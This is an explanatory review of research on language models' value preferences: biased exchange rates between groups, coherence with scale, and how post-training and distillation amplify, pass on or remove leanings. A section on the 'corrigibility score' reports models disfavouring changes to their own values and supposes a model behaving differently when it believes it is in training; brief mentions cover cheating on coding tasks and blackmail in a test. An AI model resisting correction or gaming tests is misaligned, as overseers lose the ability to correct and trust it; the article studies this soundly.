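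The harm from biased advice also depends on whether people follow it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much money to donate to charity. They gave £25.80 on average after talking to a language model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment did not test whether advice affects which of two charities people choose. Advice could have more influence on that choice, since people may have no strong view to begin with.

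No such check exists when software automatically acts on a model's ranking of patients or applicants. For these uses it makes more sense to study the decisions themselves. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for both its probabilities and its decision, then work out which weights on the possible outcomes would best explain the decision. This separates the model's probability estimates from how it values the outcomes. Forced-choice scores can still help an auditor decide what to test. If those scores place Nigerians far above Americans, the auditor can change only the nationality in a set of patient files and see whether the order of treatment changes.

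## What greater scale changes

Whether these biases fade as models improve depends on which outcomes the models prefer. This is separate from coherence, which is how well a single ranking accounts for a model's choices. A perfectly coherent model could rank one nationality's lives above another's every time.

Greater coherence can make a bias more harmful. In the earlier hypothetical model with an exchange rate of 20 to 1, halving the noise raises the share of choices favouring group 1 from 86% to 98%. A larger, less noisy model could therefore treat group 2 much worse even if the exchange rate stayed the same.

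### The trends reported in 2025

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open and five proprietary models from 2024 or earlier and used scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, to measure scale. In models with higher scores, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately (a correlation of 75.6%). Preference cycles also became rarer, falling below 1% of triples in the largest models.

Larger models also handled uncertainty more consistently. A coherent agent's utility for a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, should equal the average utility of the prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The gap between the two shrank as MMLU scores rose (a correlation of −87.4%). The team then tried to predict utilities from the internal activity of three Llama models. The predictions were close to chance for the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters (the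 numbers that training adjusts), but nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities for the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model's activity therefore contains information about the ranking, but the model may not use it to choose.

MMLU score is an imperfect proxy for model size, because more data or better post-training can also raise it. The best models in the study already scored almost 90%, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

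### Coherence in later models

*Your model organisms might be fried* (Tan, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), an informal research note, found that more capable models within a family had more coherent preferences. Across families, coherence also tended to rise with capability, but not steadily among the strongest models. Its measure of coherence, decisiveness, is the average of |2P − 1| over all pairs of outcomes, where P is the fitted probability of choosing one outcome over the other. Decisiveness is 0% for a model that is evenly split on every pair and 100% for one that always makes the same choice within each pair.

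Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, measured decisiveness at 65.3% for Qwen3-14B, 84.8% for Llama 3.3 70B and 67.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, meaning that the models pick their preferred outcome in a pair about 83%, 92% and 84% of the time. DeepSeek's model has 284 billion parameters, 20 times as many as Qwen's, but is hardly more decisive. However, it uses only some of its parameters for each word, so total size overstates the difference between the two. A low score can also mean that a model rates many outcomes as about equally good.

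Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test. They took 100 outcomes from the original list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For example, one set runs from a person feeling "a faint flicker of contentment" for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. Each model compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose an outcome as it becomes more desirable. The table shows how often the models met this standard across all seven versions.

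| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not emerge from scale. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both settings, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passed 60.0% of the time. Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model, especially the smallest.

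However, the pass rate partly rewards one-sided choices, because a model that always picks the happiness, or always picks the alligator, passes without responding to the ladder at all. Claude Opus 4.6's choices varied little across the seven versions. With reasoning, they showed a statistically reliable trend in only 58.0% of comparisons, compared with 86.1% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, which had the lowest pass rate in the table. This flaw doesn't explain the whole result, though, because Mini also scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 on a more forgiving measure of how closely the choices follow any steady trend.

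Coherence also varied by subject. Without reasoning, the average pass rate was 68% for outcomes about life and species but 40% for religion. A model's high overall coherence is therefore weak evidence that it has a stable ranking of religious groups.

### Whether models come to agree

Mazeika and colleagues also reported that models' utilities grow more alike with scale. They compared the utilities of 21 models in pairs using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of utilities are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. More capable models were more similar to one another. The spread of utilities among models with similar MMLU scores fell almost linearly as the scores rose (a correlation of −97.6%).

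The evidence for that correlation is weaker than it looks. Each group consists of a model and its four nearest neighbours, so adjacent groups share most of their members, which smooths the trend. The six most capable models also came from only three developers: OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba.

Some of the convergence may reflect the rise in coherence rather than preferences becoming more alike. Suppose two models have identical underlying preferences, but random error accounts for half the variation in each one's fitted utilities. Their utilities would correlate at only 0.5. If error fell to a tenth of the variation, the correlation would rise to 0.9, although neither model's preferences had changed. A fair test would have to correct for this noise and compare models within one category at a time, such as nationality.

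The team suggests that shared pretraining data drives the convergence. Models trained to predict much the same text should make similar predictions, and perhaps similar evaluations. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) supports the claim about predictions, finding that larger models trained from different random starting points converge faster and further in what they predict. But the agreement was mainly on frequent words and grammatical words such as "the". On other words, which presumably matter more for values, models could end training further apart than they began.

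Newer models agree with each other more on at least one kind of judgement. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared which passages people and models chose to highlight in 120 web documents. The smallest models agreed with each other about as much as human readers did (0.041 against 0.040 on the paper's scale). Agreement was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026, and it rose more with recency than with size. This suggests that something besides size is making models alike, perhaps more similar training data or methods. However, highlighting passages is very different from weighing lives, so the same trend may not hold there.

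Models can also have consistent preferences that differ from one another's. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. All the models ranked the investments consistently and were averse to risk, but the degree of risk aversion varied by developer, so models from different developers would choose different portfolios from the same options. None of these later studies repeats the comparison of fitted utilities, so they can't show whether the convergence found in 2025 has continued.

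### Base models and their post-trained versions

Mazeika and colleagues list only chat models, which have already been through post-training. Developers generally train these models to be helpful and to avoid harm, so similar post-training could also have made their utilities alike. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare chat models with their base models, which have learned only to predict text.

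Base models are hard to test with forced choices because they have not learned to answer in the required form. Liu and colleagues therefore began every run with SFT to teach the model to give an option number where the answer belongs. Without this training, erratic answers caused by unfamiliarity with the format might look like a lack of preferences.

Ajayi and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the probability that the base version of GLM-4.5 gave to each answer. The base model passed their ladder test 10.1% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the post-trained version without reasoning. In their online summary of *Incoherent Values?*, they take this as strong support for the view that a base model contains many possible characters and post-training selects from them.

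The two scores were measured too differently to support so strong a reading. The post-trained model's choice rates came from 20 replies, so adjacent versions often tied, and ties count as passes. The base model's rates were exact probabilities, which almost never tie, so a tiny dip could make it fail. On the measure of how closely choices follow a steady trend, the base model scored slightly higher than the post-trained model, at 0.964 against 0.957.

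Better evidence that post-training affects coherence comes from two versions of Qwen3-14B, whose differences can't be due to size. Nutter and colleagues made one by training the base model further on web text and then post-training it on 200,000 examples. Qwen's developer post-trained the other much more extensively. The first version's decisiveness was 18%, which means the preferred outcome won about 59% of the time. The second's was 65.3%, which means it won about 83% of the time. The extra web text may account for some of the difference.

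Post-training also changes the content of preferences. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracked the preferences of OLMo-3-7B across its training stages, all of which are public, using 43,960 requests that each set two values against each other. A separate model judged the written replies, so the base model didn't have to answer "A" or "B". The ranking of values changed most during SFT on ordinary instructions and during DPO, and very little during the final reinforcement learning. Values related to safety rose during SFT, then fell during DPO. Many of these values moved together with the model's general tendency to refuse, so there were fewer separate changes than the long list of values suggests.

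These changes don't all make models more alike. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and post-trained models on questions where a person's own preference conflicts with a cultural norm. Post-training moved Llama strongly, and Qwen mildly, towards allowing the personal preference, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards the norm. Some differences also come from the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* examined ten open reward models, which developers build from language models, and found that those based on Llama favoured words about agency while those based on Google's Gemma favoured words about communion. Shared pretraining data may still make models more similar, but evidently not enough to remove such differences.

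### The corrigibility score

If larger models hold their preferences more firmly, developers might find them harder to correct. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models object to such changes with what they call a corrigibility score, corrigibility being the willingness to accept changes to one's values. They took pairs of outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 and receiving a coffee mug, and noted which one the model preferred. They then added a new outcome to the list, a future in which the model's preference had reversed, so that it would rather have the mug. The severity of a reversal is the gap between the two original utilities:

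Δ = |U(o₁) − U(o₂)|.

The score is the correlation between a reversal's severity and the model's utility for it. A negative score means that the model tends to assign lower utility to more severe reversals. Scores tended to fall as MMLU rose, with a correlation of −64.0%.

Lower noise could again explain part of this fall. If a small model's utilities are mostly random, its score will be close to zero even if it is biased against having its preferences reversed. A larger model with the same bias would get a clearly negative score because its utilities are more consistent.

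A model can also have good reason to dislike a severe reversal of its preferences. If it strongly prefers falling poverty to an asteroid impact, it should rate a future in which it prefers the asteroid as a bad one. The score can't distinguish this from an attachment to its own values regardless of what they are. The score is also weak evidence about repairing biases, since the utilities a model assigns to two nationalities usually differ by far less than those it assigns to falling poverty and an asteroid impact.

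The score measures only a stated preference about a described future. The team says its results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values. Training adjusts a model's parameters whether or not the model would choose the result. To resist, the model would have to act on that preference, for example by behaving differently when it believed it was in training. This experiment did not test for that.

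### Larger models are not reliably fairer

Scale has made models' preferences more orderly overall, with exceptions among recent models, but there is little evidence that it makes them fairer. Larger models more strongly disfavoured outcomes in which an AI gains power by coercion (a correlation of −63.6% with MMLU), but these were chat models, so safety training rather than scale could be responsible. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared different sizes within the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral families, from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, and found no systematic link between size and willingness to endorse limits on human rights.

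In arctotherium's tests, the exchange rate between nonwhite and white lives was also less extreme in the larger model, at about 20 to 1 for GPT-5 and almost 100 to 1 for GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 may have a weaker bias, or it may only be more sensitive to the number of people saved. Greater capability doesn't guarantee the same treatment in every task. Of the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context.

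## How post-training creates, amplifies and passes on preferences

Since greater scale doesn't reliably make models fairer, the data and methods of post-training are the obvious places to look for the source of a bias. It is hard to trace a bias to commercial training data, because they mix many kinds of material and nobody knows how much of it favours each group. Liu and colleagues instead built small datasets with a known share of opinions from each of two groups, trained models on them in five ways, and compared each model's leaning with that of its data.

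### Training on a known mixture of opinions

The questions come from OpinionQA, a collection of about 1,500 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center asked Americans between 2017 and 2021. Liu and colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

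Half of these questions went into the training data, each in 25 paraphrased versions. Each pair of groups had eleven datasets with the same questions. Across these datasets, the share of answers that came from group 1 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

Before post-training, the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B picked the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions, so their answers were not evidence of any opinions left over from pretraining.

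The five training sequences were SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, SFT then DPO then GRPO, and SFT then GRPO then DPO. The last stage of each sequence used the mixture under test, and any earlier stages used balanced data.

An SFT example contains one group's answer. A DPO example contains both groups' answers, and group 1's is the chosen one in the required share of pairs. In GRPO, the training program randomly picks one group's answer to each question, with the required probability, and rewards whichever of the model's eight replies match it.

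The agreement score is the number of a model's answers that match group 1's most common answer, divided by the number that match either group's. If 81 answers out of 100 match group 1, nine match group 2 and ten match neither, the score is 81/90, or 0.9. A score of 0.5 would mean that the model matches both groups equally often.

The amplification score measures how much further the model leans than its data did. If p is the share of the data that comes from group 1, then

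amplification = agreement − p when p is above 0.5, and

amplification = p − agreement when p is below 0.5.

If 70% of the data and 90% of the matching answers favour group 1, amplification is 0.2. A model can still favour group 1 when its amplification is zero or negative. For example, a model trained on 80% group 1 answers with an agreement score of 0.6 after training has an amplification of −0.2.

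### How much the leaning grows

The table shows amplification averaged over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight mixtures that were neither balanced nor one-sided. The last column gives the models' confidence after balanced training, on a scale from 0 (every option equally probable) to 1 (certainty).

| Training sequence | Amplification, covered questions | Amplification, uncovered questions | Confidence after balanced data |
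|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.15 | −0.05 | Below 0.25 |
| SFT, DPO | 0.17 | −0.07 | About 0.7 |
| SFT, GRPO | 0.09 | −0.08 | About 0.5 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.04 | −0.10 | Above 0.9 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 0.13 | −0.09 | Almost 0.8 |

On the covered questions, whose meaning appeared in the training data, every sequence amplified the imbalance on average. Of the 45 combinations of model, groups and sequence, only Qwen on education after SFT, GRPO and DPO did not amplify it (−0.06). The averages are large relative to the maximum possible. A model whose data are 90% from one group can't amplify the imbalance by more than 0.1, and the highest possible average across the eight mixtures is 0.25. SFT followed by DPO reached two thirds of that.

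A developer therefore can't rely on a model's preferences to match the proportions in its training data. SFT on data that were 60% Democratic gave Llama an agreement score of 0.72. When 80% of the answers came from college graduates, the score was 0.97, so the less educated group's view had nearly vanished from Llama's answers. The order of the training stages also matters, since amplification was three times as high when DPO came last as when GRPO came last.

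The leaning spread more weakly to uncovered questions, which had no counterpart in the training data. On these questions, agreement followed the training mixture between about 30% and 70%, but levelled off beyond that range. Among the Llama models that Liu and colleagues later used as teachers, those trained to lean in opposite directions differed by 63 percentage points on covered questions and 29 on uncovered ones. Balanced training data did not guarantee balance on uncovered questions, where agreement scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.67.

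Amplification persisted with different random seeds, when training started from chat models, and when the SFT data contained five general-knowledge questions for every opinion question. Opinion questions probably make up much less than a sixth of real post-training data, and the effect at that lower share is unknown.

### Why the methods differ

The training objectives explain much of this pattern. Suppose 60% of the examples for a question give group 1's answer, and the model starts out evenly split. SFT trains a model to match how often each answer occurs in the examples, so the optimal probability for group 1's answer is 60%. If the model then samples its replies, 60% of them will match group 1.

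However, Liu and colleagues recorded only the most probable option, so a model that had learned the 60% perfectly would count as choosing group 1's answer every time. If the answers were distributed at random over the 25 versions of each question, such a model would have an average amplification of about 0.21, more than the 0.15 they measured for SFT. This scoring may therefore account for all of SFT's amplification.

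They tested for this with a second score, based on the model's full probabilities:

agreement = 1/2 + (d₂ − d₁)/(2d₁₂).

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the model's distribution of answers to each group's distribution, and d₁₂ is the distance between the two groups. Amplification fell, most for SFT, but did not disappear, and they conclude that recording only the top answer did not cause the amplification.

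This check is weaker than it seems, because the two groups often gave similar answers. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans agree with a statement. If 70% of the training examples agree and the model copies that share exactly, d₁ is 0.15, d₂ is 0.25 and d₁₂ is 0.10. The agreement score is then 1 and the amplification 0.3, even though the model has reproduced its data perfectly. The design also ignores the 45% of Democrats in this example who disagree, because it uses each group's most common answer to represent the whole group.

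DPO amplifies the probabilities themselves. Its loss is lowest when

σ(βh) = p,

where h is the change in the log-odds of group 1's answer over group 2's, and β is a setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Solving for h gives ln(p/(1 − p))/β. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1, so a 60% share gives h = 0.405/0.1, or about 4. For a model that starts at 50%, that means a probability of 98%. A small majority in the data can therefore become near-certainty in the model.

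The same formula may explain why models were so confident after DPO on balanced data. Each question had 25 versions, so an exactly even split was impossible, and the optimum for a 14-to-11 split is already 92%.

GRPO should in principle amplify even more, because the best strategy is to always give the majority's answer. If group 1 has a 60% share, a model that always gives group 1's answer is rewarded 60% of the time, while one that gives it in 60% of its replies is rewarded 52% of the time. Yet the sequences ending in GRPO amplified least, probably because training stopped well short of this optimum.

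Liu and colleagues suggest that the cause is GRPO's weak training signal when most replies agree. If a model gives one answer 98% of the time, all eight replies will be the same for about 85% of prompts. DPO leaves models confident, so a GRPO stage that follows it gets little training signal. DPO doesn't have this problem when it follows GRPO, because its pairs come from the dataset.

The low amplification after SFT, DPO and GRPO is therefore partly due to the model shifting too little toward its training data. Llama's agreement with evangelicals was still 0.15 even when the last stage contained no evangelical answers, whereas SFT alone lowered it to 0.06 with data that were 10% evangelical. A method that changes a model so little is also poorly suited to removing an existing preference.

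### Opinions or option numbers

In most cases, reversing the order of the options also reversed the effect of the training data, so models trained on mostly Democratic answers gave more Republican ones. During training, the options for each question had always appeared in the same order, so the models had at least partly learned which numbers to pick. Rewording the instructions made little difference.

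This is a serious problem for reading the results as a study of values, because a habit of picking high numbers is not a preference for an opinion. Asking each question in both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, would have cancelled much of the habit's effect. The habit could also explain some of the spread to uncovered questions. On the covered religion questions, the evangelicals' answer had the higher number 67% of the time. If the uncovered questions were similar, a model could agree with evangelicals there just by picking high numbers.

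The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about how training methods exaggerate patterns in their data than about how models acquire political or religious views. Results on standard social bias tests support this conclusion, because they didn't consistently follow the opinion mixture.

Reasoning reduced amplification, but the models still learned the leaning. For these runs, GPT-5.4 wrote a short chain of reasoning supporting each answer in the SFT and DPO data, and the trained models reasoned before they chose. Their agreement scores stayed close to the share in the data, and average amplification became negative for the two sequences ending in DPO.

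One possible explanation is that the model commits to a side early in its reasoning. Small differences between questions could then decide which side it takes, so the results across many questions would roughly follow the mixture. The models were almost certain of their answers after reasoning, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A user would still notice little hesitation in any single answer.

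### Which stage sets a model's stance

Developers rarely choose the mixture of opinions in their training data on purpose. Bhatia and colleagues studied two popular SFT datasets meant to teach models to follow instructions. In WildChat, which consists of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, 72.3% of the relevant examples took a neutral stance. In Alpaca, which consists of synthetic tasks, 67% of the relevant examples supported the position in question.

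One study trained Llama and Qwen models separately on WildChat and Alpaca, two general-purpose datasets, and asked them 550 questions on 11 topics. GPT-4o judged whether each reply supported, opposed or stayed neutral. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, the probability of a neutral reply about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, coming close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, the probability of a supportive reply rose by 15 points. The model's stance on immigration therefore depended on which dataset was used, although neither was designed to influence it.

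Preference training on standard datasets changed these stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal. That description is fair for DPO, which moved support by seven points or less on abortion, immigration and climate change. It is harder to accept for SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point. SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points, not far below the shifts they attribute to SFT.

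To find out whether the data or the methods limited the change, the researchers had another model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When training favored the supporting answers, DPO raised the Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF, left it unchanged. When training favored the opposing answers, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition.

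PPO penalises a model for departing from its SFT version, and the shifts grew when Bhatia and colleagues weakened this penalty. Liu and colleagues switched off the corresponding penalty in GRPO, so reinforcement learning could move their models further. SimPO stops widening the gap between the chosen and rejected answers once the chosen one leads by a fixed margin. With DPO, a higher β produced larger shifts, although it would produce smaller ones at the optimum, so those runs probably ended long before reaching it. The effect of post-training on a model's values therefore depends on the settings and length of training as well as the method.

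There is some evidence that SFT is just as important in the largest models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* applied Gemini's usual SFT to the pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models scored much like the finished products on tests of moral dilemmas, harmful replies, needless refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The team warns against assuming the same of other model families. It also didn't test exchange rates or opinions, so the parallel with immigration is suggestive at best.

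### Reward models with leanings of their own

The reward model used in RLHF is another possible source of bias, because it inherits some leanings from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* tested this by having reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the reward models on the same preference data, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

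The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the underlying models, including the versions that had only been pretrained, so human preference data can't have created it. To test whether preference data removes it, the team trained its own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two close together, and both still differed from a reward model based on Qwen.

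A developer could thus collect balanced judgements from annotators and still train a chatbot on scores that lean one way. The size of this effect is uncertain because the evidence covers only scores for single words, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on those scores. Preferring words like "freedom" to words like "love" is also very different from preferring one nationality's lives. But the base model and the annotators are both possible reasons why two companies' models differ after similar post-training.

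### Passing a leaning on through other tasks

In distillation, the larger model's answers often have nothing to do with opinions. Liu and colleagues tested whether a leaning can pass to a smaller model through such answers. They trained pairs of Llama-3.1-8B models to lean in opposite directions and had these teachers answer 5,000 questions from each of GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and WinoGrande (common sense). Three student models with 1 to 3 billion parameters then trained on the teachers' answers to one question set at a time.

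The measure of transfer is the difference in agreement score between students of opposing teachers. Because both students start from the same model, any leaning that model already had largely cancels out.

| Model | Gap on covered questions (percentage points) | Gap on uncovered questions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers, Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Student, Llama-3.2-3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
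| Student, Qwen3-1.7B | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Student, OLMo-2-1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The average gap was positive for every student, set of tasks, pair of groups and training sequence, which would be unlikely if nothing had passed from teacher to student. But the students took on only 2% to 9% of their teachers' gap on covered questions, which for Qwen is one or two answers in a hundred.

Some of the transfer may come from the option numbers again. On WinoGrande, where the answers are "1" or "2", some teachers picked "1" for 13% of the questions and others for 95%, and two opposing teachers differed by up to 65 points. A student could copy this habit and apply it to the opinion questions. But this can't explain all of the transfer, because a leaning also passed through MMLU, where the options have letters and the teachers chose each letter about equally often, and through GSM8K, where the teachers wrote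 out their solutions.

Researchers call this kind of hidden transfer subliminal learning. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) recount in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that Cloud and colleagues showed a teacher model that favors a particular animal can pass that preference to a student model through data from which every reference to the animal has been removed. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different random starting parameters. Their explanation was that training a student on the teacher's output moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's, provided that both models started with the same parameters.

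Tang and colleagues found that preferences pass from teacher to student much more readily when both start from the same model, but can also pass between different models. They trained small base models on number sequences written by a teacher with a favourite animal. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students ended up favouring the animal more than any student in the control group did, typically by 35 percentage points. Between the Pythia and OLMo families, only 14% did, typically by 2.5 points. The small gaps that Liu and colleagues measured fit this pattern, except that their Llama student, which belongs to the same family as its teachers, didn't take on more of their leaning than the OLMo student did. Copied answering habits would explain this exception more easily than a shared starting model.

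Simple patterns can carry a preference. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that kept only how often the teacher had used each number. This preserved between 40% and 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so other patterns must matter too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that pushes its replies towards the trait. Tang and colleagues found more transfer where such vectors worked well, but the link disappeared once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference.

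Hidden transfer may also depend on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In one of their experiments, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its replies about favourite animals before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards. The effect almost vanished when they used many more additional parameters, and it was absent when they trained the whole model. It also faded when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those used in training.

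This matters for the mathematics result because Liu and colleagues trained their students with LoRA. They found even stronger amplification when they repeated the amplification experiments with full training, but they don't report repeating the distillation experiments that way. Tang and colleagues did observe hidden transfer with full training in a small Pythia model, so it doesn't always require LoRA. The dependence on context that Nief and colleagues report might also help explain why the students' gaps were so small, because opinion questions look quite different from worked mathematics problems.

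Companies may pass on more of a teacher model's preferences than these experiments suggest. In a common form of distillation, the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. These probabilities contain far more information than a finished answer. Tang and colleagues found that this method transferred preferences more consistently and with less training. A few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did.

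A teacher's measured preference only roughly predicts how much of it students will pick up. Liu and colleagues chose teachers with similar agreement scores, yet those trained with SFT and GRPO passed on the most and those trained with SFT and DPO the least. Tang and colleagues used written documents to give teachers a preference. Moving the relevant statements from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers about as biased but greatly reduced how much of the preference their students learned.

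Filtering out suspicious examples offers little protection when the examples are correct solutions to mathematics problems. Filtering can fail even for traits that are visible in the data. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing SFT examples with undesirable properties often works surprisingly poorly. It examines traits in Gemini including negative emotion, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. A developer who trains a model on another model's answers therefore needs to test the trained model for preference biases, even if the training data look harmless.

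## Changing an existing preference, and whether the change holds

A developer who finds a bias in a trained model can train the model further or adjust its internal activity while it runs. Either approach can bring a measured score to its target. Whether the score stays there depends partly on how the model reached it.

### Rewriting utilities towards a citizens' assembly

In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot deliberate on a public question. Mazeika and colleagues used a simulated one to decide what a model's preferences should be. For each forced-choice question, they had Llama 3.3 70B play six American citizens, who each voted for one of the two outcomes. The citizens' age, gender, ethnicity, job, income, marital status and state were drawn from census data, and their party was assigned at random. The published procedure describes no discussion between them.

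They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce the votes. If p is the share of citizens who voted for option A, the loss on one question is

L = −p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B),

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. This loss is lowest when P(A) equals p. If four of the six citizens vote for A, the model does best by answering "A" 67% of the time, and the loss penalises it for always answering "A". A second term penalises changes in the model's internal activity on ordinary instructions, so that it keeps its other abilities.

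The data consisted of 12,746 questions about 373 outcomes. Llama trained on 10,196 of them, and its agreement with the assembly's majority on the other 2,550 rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Training removed about two thirds of the disagreements. Some of the remaining disagreements may be noise in the target, because six votes are a small sample. An outcome that 60% of such citizens favour would lose the vote about 18% of the time and tie 28% of the time.

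The test questions were new, but they probably reused outcomes from the training questions. Mazeika and colleagues describe setting aside a fifth of the questions and don't mention setting aside any outcomes. The average outcome appeared in about 68 questions, so roughly 55 of those would have been in the training data. A model could do well on the test by learning one value for each of the 373 outcomes, without learning anything it could apply to a new outcome.

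The paper's evidence that the training generalised is its map of political preferences, on which the trained model moved away from the cluster of other language models. This would be good evidence if the policy proposals used to make the map were absent from the training data, but the paper's description of the data doesn't make clear whether they were.

Phan and colleagues' training for balanced political writing brought exchange rates closer to equality as a side effect, but Mazeika and colleagues don't report exchange rates after their training. One of their diagrams shows a rate of one American life to five Norwegian lives becoming one to one, to illustrate the goal, not to report a result. Agreement with the majority can't substitute for exchange rates because it ignores the size of the gaps between utilities.

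Matching the assembly wouldn't necessarily produce an even rate either. All the simulated citizens were American, and the prompt told them to take their personal biases into account. If they preferred to save Americans, the method would have taught Llama to do the same. The prompt also gave the two parties asymmetrical instructions, telling Democrats not to assume far-left views and Republicans not to assume moderate ones. Since another Llama model cast all the votes, the experiment shows that SFT can make one language model imitate another's choices, but not that those choices resemble what a real assembly would decide.

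### Training a biased model again

Liu and colleagues tested removal more systematically, using the same survey questions and mixtures of opinions as in their work on amplification. They started with eleven Llama models that SFT had given different party leanings, with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. For each model, they then varied the mixture in a final round of training, looking for one that would bring the score to 0.5, or equal agreement with both parties.

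A second round of SFT could reverse the original leaning in every model. The score crossed 0.5 when between 40% and 60% of the new training answers were Democratic, however strong the original leaning was. The same was true of Qwen and OLMo models. SFT pulls a model towards the proportions in its training data, so with enough training the original leaning has little effect on the final one.

DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they began. DPO's objective implies this, because the change in log-odds at its optimum, ln(p/(1 − p))/β, is zero when the data are evenly split.

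To remove a leaning, the data have to favour the other side, and a stronger leaning needs a larger majority. If a model gives the Democratic answer 1% of the time (log-odds of −4.6) and β is 0.1, as in these experiments, DPO would need 61% Democratic data to make the two answers equally likely. A model that gives the Democratic answer 0.01% of the time would need 72%. The Llama results were close to these predictions. A model trained only on Republican answers still leaned Republican after DPO with 60% Democratic data, was roughly balanced at 70% and leaned Democratic at 80%. A developer who uses DPO therefore has to measure the existing bias before choosing the data, because a balanced dataset may leave that bias unchanged.

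GRPO could fail to reverse a preference even with completely one-sided data. Liu and colleagues took the Llama model trained only on Republican answers and rewarded only Democratic ones, but the model still leaned Republican. The likely cause is again GRPO's weak training signal when nearly all of a model's replies agree. In the opposite case, a model trained only on Democratic answers and then rewarded only for Republican ones became balanced at best.

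The table shows how many of the eleven starting models never reached equal agreement under any final mixture.

| Training sequence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, SFT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT, DPO | 2 at most | 2 at most | 2 at most |
| SFT, GRPO | 2 at most | 2 at most | 2 at most |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that combining DPO and GRPO generally makes a preference harder to remove. But some of the extra resistance may come from an extra round of biased training. Every stage before the last used the original biased mixture, so models in the three-stage sequences went through two biased rounds before the attempted repair, while the others went through only one. The order of the methods also has no consistent effect. Ending with DPO worked for all the OLMo models but failed for seven of the Qwen models.

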